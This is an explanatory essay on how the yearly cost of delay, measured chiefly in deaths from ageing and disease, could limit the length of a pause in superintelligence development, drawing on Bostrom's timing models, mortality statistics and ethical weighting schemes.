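# How the cost of delay limits the length of an AI pause

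## What does it mean to put a limit on the length of an AI pause?

An AI pause is a deliberate halt or delay in developing or deploying more capable artificial intelligence. A company might hold back a finished system, a government might forbid large training runs, or a group of states might sign a treaty. People who call for a pause usually expect AI to match humans across nearly all intellectual work (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) and then to far exceed the best human abilities in nearly every field (superintelligence). They fear that a superintelligence with the wrong goals could kill everyone, and they hope researchers could use the extra time to learn how to prevent this.

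Other writers take that danger seriously but still think a pause can last too long. Advanced AI might cure diseases and slow ageing, so each year without it has a cost of delay, which is whatever people lose because the benefits arrive a year later. If that cost keeps growing while each further year of waiting adds less safety, the pause should end at some point. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease. The disease will kill him before long if it isn't treated. Surgery may also kill him, but a more skilful surgeon may become available if he waits. He has to decide whether to have the operation and, if so, when.

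### Weighing one more year

Bostrom assumes for this comparison that the waiting ends at a single moment, which he calls the launch, when superintelligence goes into use at full scale. He grants in a footnote that there may be no such moment, since real systems may spread through many small advances and deployments, but he expects the reasoning to still apply.

Suppose that a launch today would have a 20 per cent chance of killing everyone (its catastrophe probability). Suppose also that safety research halves the remaining risk each year, and that a year of delay does as much harm as 2 extra percentage points of catastrophe probability. These numbers are invented to show how to weigh the risk of launching against the harm of delay.

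| Years waited | Risk removed in the latest year | Risk still left | Cost of that year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 points | 10% | 2 points |
| 2 | 5 points | 5% | 2 points |
| 3 | 2.5 points | 2.5% | 2 points |
| 4 | 1.25 points | 1.25% | 2 points |

The first year of the pause removes 10 points of risk, far more than the cost of delay, and the third removes 2.5, slightly more than the cost. The fourth would remove only 1.25 points at a cost of 2, so the pause should end after three years. Researchers halve the remaining risk every year, so each year removes less than the one before, even though they haven't slowed down.

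A pause that follows this rule ends before AI is safe. In the example, the launch goes ahead with a 1-in-40 chance of killing everyone, because the harm from further delay would outweigh the reduction in risk. Anyone who finds this intolerable has a reason to examine closely the 2-point figure and the assumptions behind it.

The pace of research has a less obvious effect. If researchers removed only a fifth of the remaining risk each year, the pause would last four years and end with a risk of about 8 per cent. If they removed only a twentieth, the first year would reduce the risk by 1 point, less than the 2-point cost of delay, so the rule would favour launching immediately at the full 20 per cent. Someone might therefore favour a short pause because they are confident in safety research or because they despair of it. In Bostrom's own models, very fast and very slow progress both favour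 an early launch.

Deciding one year at a time whether to extend a pause works only while each year brings less progress than the year before. If researchers expected a burst of progress in year six, it might be right to continue the pause through an unproductive year five. Bostrom expects such a burst once researchers can study a working AGI directly, which is why he would place the pause close to human-level AI.

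### What a year of waiting costs

The 2 points in the table combine quite different losses. The most direct is the deaths of people now alive who might have been saved if better medicine had arrived sooner. During a pause, people also remain exposed to wars, engineered diseases and other dangers that a well-behaved superintelligence might help avert.

People who survive the delay also lose something, because their good years arrive later. A person in chronic pain who gets an effective treatment in 2040 instead of 2035 has had five more years of pain. In Bostrom's models this loss usually matters less than one might expect, because if life after a successful launch is expected to be long and good enough, surviving until then matters most.

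Delay also reduces the resources available in space. Stars burn whether or not anyone uses their energy, so a civilisation that begins to spread later has less of it left to use. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom, 2003) measures this loss in potential lives.

How heavily each of these losses should weigh depends on whose lives count.

### Whose loss counts

If a drug for a fatal heart condition reaches hospitals in 2035 instead of 2030, the delay is bad for a seventy-year-old woman who dies of the condition in 2033, because she loses years she would have lived. On the person-affecting view, an outcome is better or worse only through its effects on particular people, here those alive now, so her lost years count as a harm of the delay.

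If everyone alive freely decided to have no children, and this last generation lived long and contented lives, nobody in particular would have lost anything. On the impersonal view the outcome would still be terrible, because the good lives of people who might come to exist also count in favour of an outcome, and those lives would never begin.

The two views have different implications for AI. On the person-affecting view, extinction is bad because it would kill some eight billion people and deprive each of them of the rest of their life. Age and disease will kill the same people anyway over several decades, so a planner can trade one danger against the other, and deaths during the delay become the main harm of waiting. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) makes this trade explicit by describing reductions in mortality as "in the same units" as existential risk (the risk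 of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential). His planner treats the certain death of a tenth of the population as equivalent to a one-in-ten chance that everybody dies. Jones concedes that many people reject this symmetry, and that rejecting it could lead them to tolerate less risk from AI.

On the impersonal view, the deaths that a decade of delay would cause are real losses, but they are small compared with extinction, which would also prevent every later generation. The same is true of the cosmic resources that delay would lose. Bostrom calculated in 2003 that, for a utilitarian who counts all possible lives, cutting existential risk by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

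The person-affecting view can also favour caution. *Superintelligence 27*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, argues that once people have a reasonable chance of living very long lives, they would lose far more from extinction than they would today, so they should be careful about trading safety for speed. The prospect of long life increases what people could lose both from waiting and from a failed launch, so a limit on the pause has to come from weighing these two losses.

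### Three claims that need separate arguments

The claim that delay has a cost is the easiest to accept. Someone can even think the cost is enormous without wanting AI to arrive sooner. The clearest example is Bostrom's 2003 paper, in which he argues that delay wastes potential lives on an almost unimaginable scale, but concludes that utilitarians who count all possible lives should put safety ahead of speed.

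The cost of delay sets a maximum length for a pause only if the gain from another year of waiting falls below the cost of that year, and does so within a period that matters to the people deciding. A limit of 10 million years would make no practical difference to them. There may also be no limit at all. If the starting risk is extremely high and research does almost nothing to reduce it, never launching is the best option in Bostrom's 2026 model, even though people would bear a cost every year.

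Whether the maximum is short depends on the numbers used. Most of the delays that Bostrom derives from his timing formula are a few years at most, but they rest on assumptions about medicine as well as AI. If doctors found an effective treatment for ageing without the help of AGI, far fewer people would die during a pause, and Bostrom allows that a launch 50 years from now might then make sense. A reader could therefore accept his argument for a maximum and still set it at 50 years.

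A short maximum length for a pause does not settle what governments should do. In the models, a planner chooses the launch date. Bostrom points out that nobody has that control and that a badly run pause could itself do harm. He says that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy.

### A date or a level of risk

A limit can be a date, so that the pause ends, for example, three years after it begins, whatever researchers have learned by then. It can also be a level of remaining risk, so that the pause ends when the probability of catastrophe has fallen far enough, however long that takes.

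In the invented example, a pause with a starting risk of 20 per cent lasted three years and ended with 2.5 per cent of risk remaining. Under the same rule, the pause would last four years if the starting risk were 40 per cent and five years if it were 80 per cent, and it would still end at 2.5 per cent. Each pause ends once the risk falls below 4 per cent, because halving a risk of 4 per cent removes 2 points, which equals the cost of a year's delay. This threshold is the stopping risk, the catastrophe probability at which the benefit of another year of waiting equals its cost. It depends on the yearly cost of delay and the pace of research, so the starting risk affects only how long it takes to reach the threshold.

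Nobody knows the starting risk, so whoever fixes a date in advance has to guess it. A wrong guess means either launching a system that is too dangerous or waiting years for little benefit. In one of his later models, Bostrom drops the fixed date. Developers instead run a series of safety tests once AGI-capable systems exist, launching early if the systems keep passing and waiting longer if they keep failing. He concludes that when safety is uncertain and tests can inform the choice, one should look for the best policy for responding to evidence, because no single launch date can be right in every case.

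A limit on risk is hard to apply because somebody has to measure the risk. Bostrom assumes that tests can identify a clearly terrible system but usually cannot distinguish a 10 per cent risk from a 20 per cent one. A regulator using such tests would mostly have to guess how a system's risk compared with a stopping risk of 4 per cent. Bostrom thinks that a rule permitting AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than an outright ban, but he doubts that officials could specify the standards precisely enough. A time limit is cruder, but anyone can check whether it has expired.

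### The main works and the opposing proposal

Bostrom argued in a 2003 paper that a utilitarian concerned with existing people must balance the risk that they die of old age against the risk of a catastrophe that kills everyone. He returned to this trade-off in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *Superintelligence 27* summarises his point: the person-affecting perspective favours speed, because people now alive are at risk of dying within the century and advanced technology might save them. Jones then asked how large an extinction risk the benefits of AI could justify, first in a working paper and then in a journal article, *The AI Dilemma* (2024). He mostly left timing aside, noting only that it may be best to delay AI for as long as the risk can still be lowered. From 2023, as calls to halt large training runs spread, critics of an indefinite moratorium brought the harm that delay would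 do to living people into the policy debate. Bostrom's 2026 paper combined these arguments by calculating how long a delay would be best from a person-affecting standpoint. He notes that most earlier work on the trade-off took an impersonal perspective.

The best-known opposing proposal comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, whose book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) treats the arrival of superintelligence as almost certain doom. The book's website carries *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, under which member states would promise never to develop or deploy superintelligence by any means, and to forbid activities that materially advance towards it. Bostrom describes the treaty Yudkowsky and Soares want as unlimited in duration.

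A pause with no end date can still be temporary. The draft's preamble refers to preventing superintelligence "under present conditions", and Bostrom observes that Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building it eventually, after what he presumes would be a very long delay. A related plan from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in Berkeley more explicitly ties the end of the pause to a level of risk rather than a date. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose halting dangerous advances until development can proceed without the risks of extinction, geopolitical instability and misuse.

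The two camps therefore disagree partly because their estimates differ. If the starting risk is close to certainty and progress on safety is slow, Bostrom's model can also produce a very long wait, or no launch at all. But the camps also disagree about how much risk can remain when a pause ends. Scher and colleagues would wait until the risks are gone, whereas anyone who limits a pause because of the cost of delay has to accept launching while some chance of catastrophe remains.

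## How many lives would a year of delay cost, and whose?

Bostrom estimates that 170,000 people die every day of disease, ageing and other causes. That is about 62 million people a year, or 0.75 per cent of everyone alive. Current projections are slightly higher. INED's *All countries*, a table of UN figures from the French demographic institute, gives a world population of 8.30 billion for 2026 and 7.7 deaths per 1,000 people. That is about 64 million deaths in the year, or 175,000 a day, and 0.77 per cent of the population.

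A one-year pause would result in 64 million more deaths only if AI would have prevented all of them. How bad each death is also depends on how much longer the person would have lived.

### Who dies in a year, and of what

According to the United Nations, people aged 80 or over accounted for 17 per cent of deaths in 1995 and will account for more than half by the late 2050s, so today's share is probably between the two. INED's birth and infant mortality rates imply that about 3.4 million children will die before their first birthday in 2026, roughly one in nineteen of all deaths. Strictly speaking, the person-affecting view excludes babies born after the pause begins.

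*Global burden of 292 causes of death in 204 countries and territories* (Naghavi, Kyu and colleagues, 2025) is the main recent source on what people die of. Heart disease and stroke were the two leading causes in 2023, as before the pandemic, while COVID-19 had dropped to twentieth. Deseret News (2025), reporting on the same research, says that heart disease, stroke, diabetes and other noncommunicable diseases cause almost two-thirds of all deaths. That would be about 42 million of the deaths projected for 2026.

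The researchers also estimate that lifestyle changes could prevent half of those deaths, or about 21 million a year, without AI. These deaths would only be postponed, though. A man who quits smoking at 50 may avoid a heart attack at 68 and die of cancer at 84. The case for hurrying AI rests on the hope that it would extend his life by much more than that.

### The simplest break-even rule

Suppose that a successful launch would save everyone who now dies, and would give everyone who reaches it the same long life. If a planner launches today with catastrophe probability *p*, a share 1 − *p* of the present population can expect to enjoy that life. If the planner waits a year, a share *m* dies in the meantime, and the launch then goes ahead at a lower probability *q*. Waiting is better when

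(1 − *m*)(1 − *q*) > 1 − *p*

or, rearranged, when *p* − *q* > *m*(1 − *q*). For small risks 1 − *q* is nearly 1, so the year has to reduce the catastrophe probability by about *m*, which is 0.77 percentage points on the 2026 figures and 0.75 on Bostrom's.

The more dangerous a launch is, the less a year of waiting needs to reduce the risk to be worthwhile. At a starting risk of 50 per cent, the reduction needs to be only about 0.39 percentage points, because half of the people who die during that year would have died in the launch anyway.

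The rule makes a long pause hard to defend for anyone who thinks the starting risk is small. If the risk is 2 per cent and a ten-year pause would halve it, the pause would reduce the risk by one percentage point. At an average of 68 million deaths a year, which allows for an ageing population, 680 million people would die during the pause, or about 8 per cent of humanity. Even a two-year pause that halved the risk would fail the test, since about 1.6 per cent of people would die during it.

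People debating a pause often put the threshold at a round 1 per cent a year. Opponents point out that a society that accepted a 1 per cent chance of extinction every year for a century would have a 63 per cent chance of destroying itself. The usual answer is that humanity would face this gamble only once, because after a successful launch there would be no further reason to trade safety for time.

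Some people think 1 per cent is much too high. One proposal starts from the death rate of Americans in their thirties, about 0.25 per cent a year, on the ground that most people mind the death of a child or a young adult far more than a death in old age. Also allowing for how much people care about their children lowers the figure to around 0.1 per cent. What a pause would have to achieve differs greatly between these thresholds.

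| Threshold per year | Basis | Cut in risk needed from a 5-year pause | Cut in risk needed from a 10-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | Rounded estimate | 5 points | 10 points |
| 0.77 points | Share of people who die in 2026 | 3.9 points | 7.7 points |
| 0.25 points | Death rate of Americans in their thirties | 1.3 points | 2.5 points |
| 0.1 points | Extra allowance for children | 0.5 points | 1 point |

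Someone who expects ten years of safety work to reduce the risk by 3 percentage points would therefore support a ten-year pause under either of the two lower thresholds and oppose it under either of the higher ones.

Defenders of the low figures point out that governments spend very little on research into ageing, and that many people ignore simple advice that would lengthen their lives. Critics reply that much of medicine already fights ageing under other names, including treatment for heart disease and campaigns against smoking, and that people would pay a great deal for a therapy that clearly worked. Neither argument settles the matter, because nobody has yet had the chance to buy a return to youth, and spending on the elderly today shows only what people will pay for a few more years of old age.

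Instead of using the yearly threshold, one can add up the expected deaths with and without a pause. This example assumes that 60 million people die each year, that AGI is 40 years away, that the population stays at 8 billion, and that a ten-year pause would cut the probability of catastrophe from 10 to 5 per cent. Without the pause, 2.4 billion people die before AGI arrives and the launch causes another 800 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.2 billion. With the pause, 3 billion die beforehand and the launch causes 400 million expected deaths, for a total of 3.4 billion. The pause therefore leads to 200 million more expected deaths.

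This is the same rule in another form, since ten years at 0.75 per cent comes to 7.5 points and the pause removes only 5. But over such a long horizon, the count is harder to make. Many of the 8 billion people exposed to a launch in 40 years haven't been born yet, so a strict person-affecting count would exclude them. Most of the people it did include would be elderly by then and dying much faster than 0.75 per cent a year. A constant death rate suits a pause that begins soon and ends within a few years.

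Bostrom's own timing models imply considerably more deaths from a year of delay. He assumes that people alive today have 40 years left on average and that their chance of dying of ordinary causes is the same every year, at 1 in 40, or 2.5 per cent. Applied to the real population, this constant mortality hazard would mean about 208 million deaths in 2026, more than three times the projected number. In reality, people with 40 years ahead of them mostly die towards the end of those years, so few of them would die during a short pause. The constant hazard moves many of the deaths forward and so exaggerates how many lives would be lost in a pause of a few years.

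### Why the rule depends on ending ageing

The break-even rule counts every death equally, so a woman of 85 who dies during the pause counts as much as a child of five who dies in a catastrophe. That makes sense if AI would have given both of them the same future, but not if it would only have cured diseases, because the child would then have lost many more years of life.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that the cures would give each person who now dies another ten years before something else killed them, and that the average person alive would have 50 years left once the cures exist. With a year of delay, 0.77 per cent of people then lose ten years each, or 0.077 years per head of population. One percentage point of extinction risk gives everyone a 1 per cent chance of losing 50 years, an expected loss of 0.5 years per head. Dividing the first figure by the second gives a threshold of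 about 0.15 points, a fifth of the original.

If AI ends ageing and everyone can expect to live for centuries, the woman of 85 loses as much as the child. The lifespan then cancels out of the division, and the threshold goes back to 0.77 points. Bostrom uses a life expectancy of 1,400 years, but 200 would give the same threshold.

So the rule holds only if the treatment also works on people who are already old. A drug that halved the speed of ageing might give a ten-year-old another 70 years and an eighty-year-old fewer than ten. The average death during the pause would again take away far fewer years of life than the average death in a catastrophe, because so many of the people who die in any year are already near the end of their lives. Bostrom's argument for hurrying depends on his assumption of rejuvenation, meaning medicine that restores the old and sick to full youthful health.

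A weaker treatment could still matter if it kept people alive until a better one came along. Longevity researchers call it "escape velocity" when each year of research adds at least a year to people's remaining lives. In that case, the ten extra years in the example might let someone live for centuries. But this depends on a second uncertain prediction, that medicine would keep improving fast enough and without long gaps.

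### How soon would anyone benefit?

Bostrom assumes in his basic model that the death rate falls at the moment of launch. But he doubts that systems just short of AGI would reduce deaths quickly, because new treatments have to go through long clinical trials and then take more time to reach enough people worldwide to matter. The same obstacles would presumably slow treatments designed by a superintelligence. A trial of whether a therapy lengthens life has to follow people long enough to see who dies, unless doctors and regulators accept an earlier sign that it works.

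This lag is a weaker reason to discount the 64 million than it appears. If rejuvenation reaches patients 15 years after launch, a launch in 2035 brings the treatment in 2050, and a launch in 2036 brings it in 2051. A one-year delay therefore still adds a year's deaths, but they occur in 2050 rather than 2035.

Gradual rollout gives the same total as immediate rollout. If the treatment reaches another tenth of patients each year for ten years, postponing everything by one year adds a tenth of a year's deaths in each of those ten years, or one full year's deaths overall. A permanent gap in access lowers the total. If a fifth of patients would never get the treatment, delay causes a fifth fewer deaths, because AI would not have saved those patients anyway.

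Lags matter more for who loses. If treatments arrive 15 years after launch, a man of 88 is unlikely to benefit whenever the launch happens, but he still shares the danger of an early one. The people with most to gain from a launch in 2035 instead of 2036 are those who would otherwise die in 2050, many of whom are in their fifties and sixties today. People who argue for speed tend to cite the dying, but with a realistic lag, most of them would die before treatments arrived.

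A lag can also reduce the number of lives lost to a pause, if people use the time to prepare. Health services could build trial networks and factories before superintelligence arrives, so that treatment followed sooner after launch. And if an unrelated bottleneck prevented every hospital from delivering rejuvenation before 2055, launching in 2036 instead of 2035 would cause no extra deaths.

How quickly AI could transform medicine is disputed. Bostrom cites *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), an essay in which Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, predicts that powerful AI could compress 50 to 100 years of progress in biology into 5 to 10. If he is right, the benefits of a launch would come within the lifetimes of most people now alive. But the break-even rule assumes an end to ageing, and the progress he predicts might not bring one. The last hundred years of medicine added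 decades to life expectancy without stopping ageing, and the next hundred years' worth could do the same, however quickly it came.

Mortality statistics can't yet show whether AI has begun to save lives. The death counts that Our World in Data takes from the UN run only to 2023, and the next update is due in July 2027. The figures for 2026 are a projection that demographers made in 2024, so they would not reflect a medical breakthrough since then.

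### What medicine could do during a pause

A pause need not stop every kind of AI. A government could ban training more capable general systems but still let laboratories use existing ones, as well as specialised programs that search for drugs or read scans. Bostrom accepts that a major advance against ageing could come from AI short of AGI, or from specialised uses of an AGI that its developers had not fully deployed. Any deaths these tools prevented would not count towards the pause's toll. If narrower AI provided a third of the eventual benefit on the original schedule, the break-even threshold would drop from 0.77 points a year to about 0.5.

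Ageing research without AGI could also make a longer wait acceptable, which is how Bostrom arrives at a possible wait of 50 years. He supposes that people become confident that the rate of age-related decline will drop by 90 per cent within five years. The wait would then expose them to five years of ordinary mortality and 45 years at roughly a tenth of it, equivalent to about nine and a half ordinary years, while allowing 50 years of safety research. The treatment wouldn't have to exist yet, because a credible prospect of it would already lengthen the life that each person could expect without superintelligence.

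Critics of the paper think it should give more weight to the possibility that mortality will fall without superintelligence. Bostrom works out what would happen if mortality fell, but he doesn't estimate how likely that is over the next 20 or 40 years or include that likelihood in his main results. Leaving it out may make the choice between superintelligence and certain death look starker than it is. Some of these critics would move the money now going into AI to research on ageing. Others who worry just as much about AI doubt that this would work, because extra money for biomedical research has a poor record of producing cures on demand.

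In reply to readers, Bostrom agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to lengthen the delay that is best for people now alive. He adds that technical progress has been slow so far and that expensive treatments might have little effect on worldwide mortality. He suggests that AI short of superintelligence might speed up the research, which he sees as another reason for any pause to come as late as possible.

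The timing of such a breakthrough matters as much as its likelihood. A therapy that arrives in 25 years would reduce the deaths caused by the thirtieth year of a pause, but not those caused by the first, because it would come too late for the people who die that year. Longevity research is therefore a better argument for continuing a long pause than for starting one, and the argument gets stronger if the research produces results during the pause.

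Brain preservation would help even people who die early in a pause. In cryonics, technicians cool a body or brain soon after legal death and store it, hoping that future medicine can revive the person. Other methods use chemicals to fix the brain's structure. If revival is possible, people who die during the pause may still benefit from superintelligence, only later. Supporters also argue that relying on cryonics is morally better than a risky launch because it risks only the life of the person who chooses it, rather than everyone's.

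The effect on the break-even rule depends on the share of dying people whom technicians preserve, multiplied by the chance of reviving them. If technicians preserved half of all people who die and revival had a 50 per cent chance of success, the cost of delay would fall by a quarter. If they preserved one person in a thousand, it would fall by only 0.1 per cent, even if revival were certain.

Bostrom's reply concentrates on the first fraction. He thinks there is at least a fair chance that existing methods preserve people well enough, and have for decades, but almost nobody signs up. Many people also find preservation less attractive than staying alive because it would interrupt their social lives. A government that wanted a long pause could try to increase sign-ups by paying for preservation. Even then, the stored patients would depend on a good outcome from AI or some other very advanced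 technology, and a failed AI launch would destroy their chances along with everyone else's.

### Whose lives the average hides

The figure of 0.77 points is an average across people with very different risks of dying. According to American actuarial figures for 2019, a 25-year-old man has about a 4.3 per cent chance of dying before he is 45, or roughly 0.2 per cent a year. If he thought only of himself, he would accept a year of delay that cut extinction risk by half a point. By the same standard, a very old woman with a one-in-ten chance of dying within the year would accept the delay only if it cut the risk by nearly 10 points, assuming that the benefits of a launch would reach her in time.

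Illness and misery have a similar effect. Bostrom argues that people whose lives are going badly can rationally accept a greater risk of death for a chance at a much better life, so the old, the sick and the poor should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable would. He doesn't claim that they actually do. They may disagree about how dangerous AI is, or care about future generations.

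People may also care about each other. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, who can wait decades in reasonable safety. But her grandchildren might want an earlier launch for her sake, and Bostrom suspects that the two kinds of concern roughly cancel out.

The effect of delay on the poor is less clear than its effect on the old. People in poor countries die younger, but they are also younger on average, which partly offsets the difference. Bostrom notes that life expectancy at birth differs by more than 25 years between the richest and poorest nations. He argues that the gap in average remaining years is much narrower, but that people in poor countries still have less time left.

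The death toll of a short pause depends on how many people die in the next few years. Africa's death rate is lower than Europe's, even though INED's figures for 2026 put life expectancy at 64.4 years in Africa and 79.6 in Europe.

| Region | Life expectancy at birth | Share aged 65 or over | Share who die in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Africa | 64.4 years | 3.8% | 0.75% |
| Asia | 75.4 years | 10.5% | 0.72% |
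| Europe | 79.6 years | 21.4% | 1.14% |
| Northern America | 80.1 years | 19.0% | 0.89% |

By this measure, a year's delay would lead to 50% more deaths in Europe than in Africa, relative to population. About one in six of the African deaths is of a child under one, and many of those children need clean water, food and existing medicines far more than superintelligence. Within a country, the poor tend to die earlier than the rich. But between continents, the case for hurrying on behalf of the poor has to rest mainly on how much AI would improve their lives, and on whether the improvements would reach them. Bostrom's paper does not cover the wider question of who would share in the gains.

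### Extra weight for the worse off

Many people hold the prioritarian view that a benefit matters more when it goes to someone who is badly off. Bostrom argues that a planner who holds this view should want superintelligence sooner than a planner who weights everyone equally should. He reasons that the worse off have less to lose from a failed launch and more to gain from a successful one, and that those who are old or ill may die before the odds improve.

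The choice of weights can change the break-even threshold substantially. Suppose the oldest tenth of the population accounts for 60 per cent of deaths. Their chance of dying in a year is then about 4.6 per cent, while everyone else's is about 0.34 per cent. With equal weights, the threshold is 0.77 points. Giving the oldest tenth double weight raises it to 1.1 points, which favours a shorter pause. Giving everyone else double weight instead lowers it to 0.57 points.

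The prioritarian therefore has to decide whether the old are worse off. They have little time left, but unlike people who die young, they have already had a long life. Bostrom considers four ways to take length of life into account.

| What makes someone better off | Who gets extra weight | Effect on the best launch date |
|---|---|---|
| More years still to come | Mostly the old | Earlier |
| More years already lived | The young | Pulls it later |
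| More years in total | People whose whole lives will be short | Earlier in rich countries, unclear in poor ones |
| Reaching about 70, with little gained after that ("full cup") | People who may die before 70 | Significantly later |

Bostrom argues against counting the years already lived, using the case of a ten-year-old and a twenty-year-old with the same genetic disease. Both will die at 30 unless they receive a therapy that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He says it seems wrong to prefer the ten-year-old just because the child has lived for less time. Total length of life seems to him a better measure, and it gives the two patients equal claims.

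Bostrom thinks that in rich countries, giving extra weight to people with shorter total lives slightly favours the old over the young. A child there will probably survive to middle age and then benefit from decades of medical progress, whereas someone of about 80 has missed most of that progress. If recent trends continue, people of around 80 therefore have the shortest expected total lives. He leaves the result open for poor countries, where many babies die.

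A breakthrough in longevity would sharpen this contrast. If a treatment that let people live to 200 were going to arrive in 25 years without AGI, a long pause would do less harm on average, but anyone who died before the treatment arrived would miss out on more than a century of life. A prioritarian would give these people much more weight and would be more willing to hurry for their sake.

The full-cup view weakens the case for an early launch the most. On this view it is bad to die before about 70, but anyone who reaches that age has had a full life and gains little from more years. Very long lifespans then lose most of their value, though a better quality of life would still count for something. The old have little at stake either way, but a failed launch could deprive the young of the seventy years they would probably have had, and the planner also gives the young extra weight.

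Bostrom thinks the view confuses old age with the things that usually come with it. People in their eighties often face pain, loneliness, failing health and poor prospects, so more years of that may understandably have limited appeal. He asks why extra years should stop being valuable to someone who has a healthy young body again, and whose friends and family can also expect to live on. If the treatment removes what makes old age bad, turning seventy is no reason for further years to lose their value.

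He adds that even today many old people want to go on living. He cites Tsevat, Dawson and colleagues (1998), who asked hospital patients aged 80 and over how much of a remaining year they would give up for excellent health. More than two-thirds would give up a month at most. People who answered on the patients' behalf underestimated how much the patients valued the time. When asked again a year later, the surviving patients were willing to trade even less.

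This is good evidence against the claim that life after 80 is worth little to the people living it, but it is weaker evidence about who should have priority. Someone can agree that another century would be wonderful for a man of 80 and still think that a girl of ten has a stronger claim to reach 80 than he has to live longer. Bostrom mentions a view of this kind, which bioethicists call "fair innings". It holds that people who would otherwise miss out on a normal lifespan should come first. Bostrom supposes that the standard for a full lifespan would rise if it became normal to live to 500.

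Until that happens, the normal lifespan is the one people have now. A supporter of fair innings could therefore agree with Bostrom about the value of a long life and still oppose an early launch, because it would risk the lives of young people who haven't yet had a normal lifespan to extend the lives of people who have.

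## How much risk of extinction would longer life justify?

Before asking how long to wait, Bostrom considers a cruder choice between launching superintelligence today and never launching it. People facing that choice would have to decide how large a chance of extinction they would accept for what a successful launch might bring. The values Bostrom gives to success and failure here carry over into his timing models, so if they are wrong, the delays he calculates from them are wrong too.

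### Surgery or Russian roulette

Some opponents of superintelligence compare building it to playing Russian roulette. Bostrom cites Hunt and Yampolskiy, who argued in *Nautilus* in 2023 that building it would be riskier. Bostrom objects that a roulette player can walk away safely, an option humanity doesn't have. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, since most people now alive will be dead within a few decades.

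He prefers the comparison with a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. Without the operation, the patient may have several months left, with a small but growing risk of a fatal heart attack each day. Surgery carries a much larger risk all at once, but if he survives, he can expect many more years in better health.

Russian roulette and a risky operation differ mainly in what happens to someone who declines. One bullet in six chambers gives a 17 per cent chance of death. A man with months to live might accept an operation at those odds, while a healthy man with nothing to gain should refuse even a 1 per cent risk.

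The average person, with about 40 years left to live, is somewhere between these two men. Few surgeons would offer someone that healthy an operation that kills one patient in six, so the comparison with surgery works only if the benefit is very large.

The comparison with surgery also works less well for consent. A patient risks his own life and can refuse, but a launch would risk everyone's life, including those of healthy children and people who object. Critics add that, in the comparison, a planner decides by counting years of life and ignores what patients want, such as a good future for their children or a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that the patient presumably makes the final decision, and that an analysis of the risks can inform whoever decides. He also expects the real decision to come from processes that aren't fully legitimate. That is a reasonable defence of doing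 the calculation, but it doesn't resolve the lack of consent.

### The 97 per cent threshold

Bostrom assumes that people have 40 years left on average without superintelligence, and 1,400 years if a launch succeeds. Let *x* be the catastrophe probability. A launch then gives each person a 1 − *x* chance of 1,400 years and an *x* chance of immediate death, so it raises life expectancy when

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

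which means that *x* has to be below 1 − 40/1,400, or 97.1 per cent. At exactly that risk, a person has a 2.9 per cent chance of living 1,400 years, which averages out at the same 40 years that he would have had anyway.

The general version allows for a change in the quality of life as well. Let *m*₀ be the mortality hazard before the launch and *m*₁ the hazard after a success. If the hazard stays constant, life expectancy is one divided by the hazard. Let *q*₀ and *q*₁ be positive weights for how good a year of life is before and after. A launch raises quality-adjusted life expectancy when

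*x* < 1 − (*q*₀ × *m*₁) / (*q*₁ × *m*₀)

Bostrom calculates how much risk of extinction longer life would justify, using two lengths of life after a successful launch. The shorter, 60 years, might apply if medicine improved but people still aged.

| Life expectancy after success | Quality unchanged | Life twice as good | Life ten times as good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,400 years | 97.1% | 98.6% | 99.7% |
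| 60 years | 33.3% | 66.7% | 93.3% |

A gain of 20 years therefore lowers the threshold to a one-in-three risk of extinction, which is still higher than most estimates of the danger. In a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers, the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on how the question was worded.

The young and the old also disagree less about how much risk to accept when the gain is larger. If success adds 20 years for everyone, a 20-year-old with 60 years left should accept a risk of up to 25 per cent, and an 85-year-old with six years left should accept up to 77 per cent. If success gives both of them 1,400 years, their thresholds rise to 95.7 and 99.6 per cent.

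### Where the 1,400 years come from

Bostrom gets the figure of 40 years by subtracting the global median age, a little over 30, from global life expectancy at birth, about 73, and rounding the result. A more careful estimate would hardly change the threshold, which would still be 96.8 per cent if people had 45 years left.

The 1,400-year figure is based on the death rate of young adults. In rich countries, between 0.05 and 0.08 per cent of healthy people aged 20 to 25 die each year, mostly from external causes such as accidents. Bostrom supposes that rejuvenation medicine would keep everyone's annual risk of death at about 0.07 per cent for life. Dividing one by 0.0007 gives an average of a little over 1,400 years. At that constant risk, half of people would die within about 970 years, and one in twenty within the first 72.

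Bostrom calls the figure of 1,400 years conservative because superintelligence could also prevent infections, accidents and suicides, and because he leaves out more radical possibilities, such as copying a mind into a computer and keeping backups. When a reader complained that he could just as well have chosen a million or a billion years, he agreed that the choice was somewhat arbitrary. He wanted to answer people who claimed or implied that a risky launch must shorten life expectancy.

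The highest risk of extinction that longer life would justify depends on life expectancy after success. It is 50 per cent for a life expectancy of 80 years, 80 per cent for 200 years, and 90 per cent for 400 years. Beyond that, the exact life expectancy matters little, since even a million years would add less than 10 percentage points.

Bostrom's estimate is generous in assuming that the death rate of young adults in rich countries, which reflects decades of peace and working institutions, would hold for more than a thousand years. If the world after a launch also had a 0.5 per cent chance each year of a disaster that killed everyone, life expectancy would be about 175 years and the threshold would fall to 77 per cent. Bostrom expects superintelligence to reduce such dangers, so he would probably reject this example. But his figure still depends on a very stable world as well as very good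 medicine.

### What the threshold does not claim

A risk just under 97.1 per cent leaves people with slightly more expected life than if nobody ever launched, but it doesn't follow that anyone should accept that risk. Bostrom told a critic that the model isn't meant to show that they should, and that calling such a risk acceptable could be highly misleading. He pointed out that the simple model ignores how years of life are distributed between people, and that an extra year may matter less to someone who already has hundreds.

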